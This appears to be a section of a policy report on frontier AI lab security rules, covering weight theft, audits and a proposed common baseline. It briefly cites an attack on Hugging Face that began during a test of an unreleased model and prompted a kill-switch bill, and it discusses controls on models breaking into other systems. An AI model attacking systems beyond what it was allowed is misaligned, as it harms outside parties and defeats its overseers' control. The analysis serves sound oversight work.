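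Companies that sign the Code agree to state which attackers their security should withstand. These must include insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state, roughly the attackers in RAND's SL3. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral had all signed by August 2025. SpaceXAI, then called xAI, signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. No major Chinese lab was among the first signatories. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they do.

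California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks. These must cover even models used only internally and describe how the company protects unreleased weights. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar.

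In September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company agreed to four layers of oversight: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board.

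The Accord includes Meta, which had refused to sign the European Code, but it requires less than the Code. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it neither creates a common auditor nor specifies how to test a company's safeguards. Its four layers concern what models can do and whether they break into other systems. Their text, reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), doesn't mention protecting weights from theft, so a lab could keep every promise in the Accord and still protect its weights poorly.

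| Rules | Security required | Who checks | After a breach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Adequate protection of the model and its infrastructure, against attackers the company names | The EU's AI Office | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | A published framework that covers the security of unreleased weights | The state's attorney general can sue | Up to $1 million per violation |
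| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | A published safety plan that covers cybersecurity | A new state office, with the attorney general able to sue | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| White House Accord | Internal controls on what models can do and whether they break into other systems | An auditor or evaluator working with the company | No legal penalty |

Under RAND's ratings, the Accord is closest to self-regulation, though its outside auditors improve on that. None of these rules sets out a detailed list of controls that every lab must have. The labs write most of the content themselves, and one document can serve several laws. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, is meant to satisfy both California's law and the European Code.

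The fines may be too small to change a lab's decision. In the two-lab game with an expected theft loss of $3 billion, each lab gains $2 billion a year by going without strong security. A fine of $1 million wouldn't change that choice, and a fine of 3% of revenue would exceed $2 billion only for a company with revenue above about $67 billion. Losing the right to sell a model would be a more serious threat. The EU can order a company to withdraw a model from the EU market, and in the United States, export restrictions kept Claude Fable 5 off the market for three weeks.

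Congress has not passed a comparable law. The FRONTIER Act, a bill from July 2026, would apply only to developers that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the original version would have barred states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in areas such as outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, one of the bill's sponsors released a summary of a new version that would let stricter state laws stand, but the full text had not appeared by the end of the month.

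Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, is defined too narrowly to cover the incident that prompted it. It would require companies to be able to shut down their most powerful systems, with penalties of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. But the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. It would therefore exclude the attack, which began during a test and involved an unreleased model.

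Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support in both parties for mandatory rules on frontier models. The law firm considers the scope and timing uncertain because the White House remains Republican. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, think states may act sooner. For example, Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) reports that a Republican legislator in Utah plans to reintroduce a bill that would require AI companies to publish their safety procedures, disclose incidents and protect whistleblowers.

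### How vague the labs' own promises are

These laws rely on the labs' own frameworks, so much of their effect depends on how specific those frameworks are. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

The scores reflect what the companies wrote down, so a lab with excellent security would score badly if its framework were short, and a lab could score well while breaking its promises. The criteria also cover much more than security, including how a company discovers new risks and who can overrule its executives. Low scores are therefore weak evidence that the labs are insecure, though they do show that outsiders can't judge the labs' security from these documents.

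Much of the problem is vague wording. Most of the companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. If a lab promises to stop training within a day of finding an intruder near its weights, an auditor can check by comparing two timestamps in a log, but a lab that promises only to consider stopping can continue training without breaking its promise. California's law may encourage such wording, since a company that promises less has fewer ways to violate its own framework.

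Few of the frameworks provide for independent checks on these decisions. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was also zero. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without clearly explaining why.

A much better standard also seems achievable. A company that adopted the best practice among the 12 companies on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Regulators could build a first common standard entirely from commitments that at least one company has already made, which would make it hard for any company to claim that a particular item was impossible. Meeting all of them together might still be harder than meeting any one, because no company has yet made all of these commitments at once.

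### What an audit could establish

In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues describe a frontier AI audit as one in which outsiders use confidential information to check a company's safety and security claims. The auditors also compare the company's practices with its own policies, the law and the best practice in the industry. Brundage and colleagues recommend auditing whole companies, because a secure model can still leak from a badly run organization.

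An auditor could test a lab's claim that nobody can open its weights without a second person's approval. The auditor would first ask for a list of every system that holds a copy, then look for copies missing from the list. Next, the auditor would check for accounts with standing access, which shouldn't exist. The auditor could then compare the record of who opened the weights with the record of approvals, interview a few engineers about what they do when nobody is available to approve a request, and try to open a weight file with a test account that has no approval.

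In the matching step, checking a random sample is a good way to find out whether a lab usually follows its rule, but a poor way to find a theft. Suppose staff opened the weights 10,000 times in a year, 100 of them without approval. An auditor who checks 300 at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 100. If a thief opened the file only once, the chance of finding it is 3%. Software could compare all 10,000 records, but it would also miss the theft if the thief had deleted the entry.

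Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance to show how much confidence an audit deserves. At the first level, the best anyone achieves today, the auditor depends heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mostly about particular systems. At the second, the auditor sees more confidential information, relies less on the company's statements and examines the whole organization. They recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading labs.

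The fourth level is the only one at which an auditor could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. According to the paper, the third and fourth levels are not yet feasible. For now, audits are therefore much better at catching carelessness than dishonesty. That is still useful, since carelessness caused many of the failures of 2026, including the open internet connections at Irregular.

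An audit can also go out of date quickly. If a lab has a 2% chance each week of making a change that invalidates the result, such as moving its weights to a new cluster, the result has a 59% chance of still being valid after six months and 35% after a year. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to list the conditions it depends on and to lapse when one no longer holds. They suggest occasional in-depth reviews of things that change slowly, like management, new reviews after major releases or incidents, and automatic monitoring of settings that change often. The evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to embed could do some of this work, if the labs let them examine security.

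Labs are reasonably worried about letting auditors in, because an auditor who has seen how every lab protects its weights is an attractive target for spies. The paper suggests showing the most sensitive material to only a few auditors, on the lab's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. The full report would go to the board and sometimes to regulators, and the public would get a shortened version.

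Auditors also need to be willing to give a paying client bad news. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties, wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs, and use standard contracts so that labs can't shop around for a lenient firm. They also propose a body to supervise the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees the financial auditors of American public companies. Several of the paper's contributors work for organizations that assess AI companies, including METR and Apollo Research, so they could benefit from more demand for audits. But they also call for tighter rules on their own profession, which makes the proposal harder to dismiss as self-interested.

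### The case for a common baseline

A rule that binds every lab removes much of the penalty for being the first to tighten security. Mitch and colleagues expect companies to worry less about the cost of security if they trust that their competitors have to meet the same requirements. OpenAI seems to want such a rule. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published on 21 October 2026, calls on governments to require security from developers, services that run models for others, businesses that deploy them, and users. Each would have to secure the systems it controls. That would also cover the cloud companies whose computers many labs rent.

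OpenAI wants governments to start with safeguards that already have broad support and strengthen them as models improve. It has a commercial interest in parts of the plan, which also calls for giving defenders access to the kind of advanced AI that OpenAI sells. The request still matters because a company that expected to gain from weak security, whether its own or its rivals', would have little reason to make it.

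However, an American law wouldn't burden every rival equally. Mitch and colleagues warn that strict rules could give an advantage to foreign competitors that don't face them, such as those in China. This matters most for expensive measures like SL5. Checking for open connections before each test takes so little effort that no lab would fall behind by doing it.

A baseline also improves security at the weakest labs, which a thief who would accept any frontier model will target. Suppose the thief's chances of success at four labs are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. The thief will choose the fourth lab. If a baseline lowers the two highest figures to 20%, it halves the thief's best chance from 40% to 20%.

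The same example shows why coverage matters. If the weakest lab stays out, the thief still has a 40% chance, and the other labs' efforts make no difference to this thief. Voluntary regimes are especially prone to this problem because the labs with the worst security have the most to lose by joining. Security requirements for federal suppliers would also miss any lab that doesn't want government customers.

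Outside checks make the baseline more credible, and there is good evidence that companies' own assurances aren't enough. When the US health department began auditing a sample of organizations under HIPAA, it found that many lacked basic protections for electronic records. The Defense Department let its contractors certify their own compliance with its cybersecurity rules, but audits in 2019 found missing controls such as multifactor authentication, and it now requires independent assessments for many contractors. These organizations already had a legal or contractual duty to comply, so a similar duty probably wouldn't be enough for AI labs without outside checks.

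Checks can also fail. Researchers tested the automated scanners that verify security in the payment card industry and found that some did not reliably detect known flaws. As a result, some businesses received certificates despite serious weaknesses, and their customers trusted them more than they should have. A regulator could reduce this risk by planting known flaws in a test system and checking whether each auditor finds them.

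Mandatory audits also depend on earlier work. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticized an earlier OpenAI plan for a federal law for listing obligations as if they could be met in any order, when some, including outside audits, had unstated prerequisites. If a law required audits next year but nobody had written the standard or trained enough auditors, the certificates labs received would mean very little.

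### The case against, and how far it holds

Companies may work to pass the audit instead of improving their security. A cybersecurity expert told Mitch and colleagues that organizations under rigid rules can treat security as a "check-the-box" exercise and assume they are safe once they have completed every step. Brundage and colleagues worry that AI audits could also become a box-checking exercise.

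Rules can avoid some of this by specifying a result. The regime for chemical plants had 18 such goals, including deterring theft and controlling access. Requiring a fence makes little sense for a university that keeps dangerous chemicals in one building on an open campus, but the university can control who enters that building. Similarly, a standard could require that a thief with one employee's account can't get the weights out within 30 days, and let each lab decide how. But auditors then have to judge whether a plan is good enough, and competent auditors may disagree. A sensible standard would probably use fixed rules for simple controls, such as sign-in credentials, and goals for the rest.

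Small companies find compliance harder. Many American firms with fewer than 50 employees report that the security rules for defence work are a serious barrier, and some avoid that work altogether. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, says different rules in every state would make this worse. Schruers also warned, Keith reports, that some services might withdraw from states where compliance becomes too difficult.

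Lawmakers usually respond by exempting small companies, but company size is the wrong test for model security because it doesn't affect whether a model is worth stealing. The AI Kill Switch Act would cover a system only if the computing used to train it cost more than $100 million. If the operator offers the system to others, it must also have earned at least $500 million in the previous year. A new lab with a very capable model but few customers could fall outside the Act. The FRONTIER Act's threshold depends only on how much computing went into training, which is a better test. Instead of exempting small labs, governments can give them free advice and testing, much as the United States already helps small defence contractors with training.

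Written rules also go out of date, and AI changes faster than most industries. Government auditors found in 2020 that the cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants had not been updated in more than ten years, and some plants considered it irrelevant. An AI standard that old would predate ChatGPT. The law behind the chemical plant rules expired in 2023, so the government can no longer enforce them.

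A law can stay useful longer if it sets the duty and leaves the technical details to a body that revises them every year. The payment card standard also lets companies use a different control if they can show it achieves the same goal. An outdated law is more dangerous when it prevents others from responding to new problems. An earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden state rules for three years, and Doug Fiefia, the Utah legislator, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI."

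A minimum can become a maximum if labs stop improving once they meet it. Industry may also set the minimum too low. For example, a 2019 government review found that the grid's standards didn't fully cover recognized best practice. No public evidence shows that a lab has weakened its security because a law required less. But some labs' policies have allowed them to relax safeguards if a rival does, and a baseline would at least limit how far they could relax them.

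The rules can also reward labs for exceeding the minimum. A regulator could publish the security level each lab has reached, much as the federal government approves cloud companies for its work at low, moderate or high impact levels. An insurer or a hospital choosing between two models would then have a reason to prefer the more secure lab. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, suggests that Congress find the strongest protections in state laws and match them nationally, which would make a low federal minimum less likely.

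Labs that follow the same rules may also have the same weaknesses. If a standard names one approved product or encryption method, a flaw in it could expose every lab at once. A standard that sets goals allows different solutions, although labs may still copy whatever passed the last audit. Auditors can also be a shared weakness, as Irregular was, because one firm may overlook the same kind of attack at every lab it audits. Changing auditors every few years would give each lab a second opinion, but more outsiders would learn how it protects its weights.
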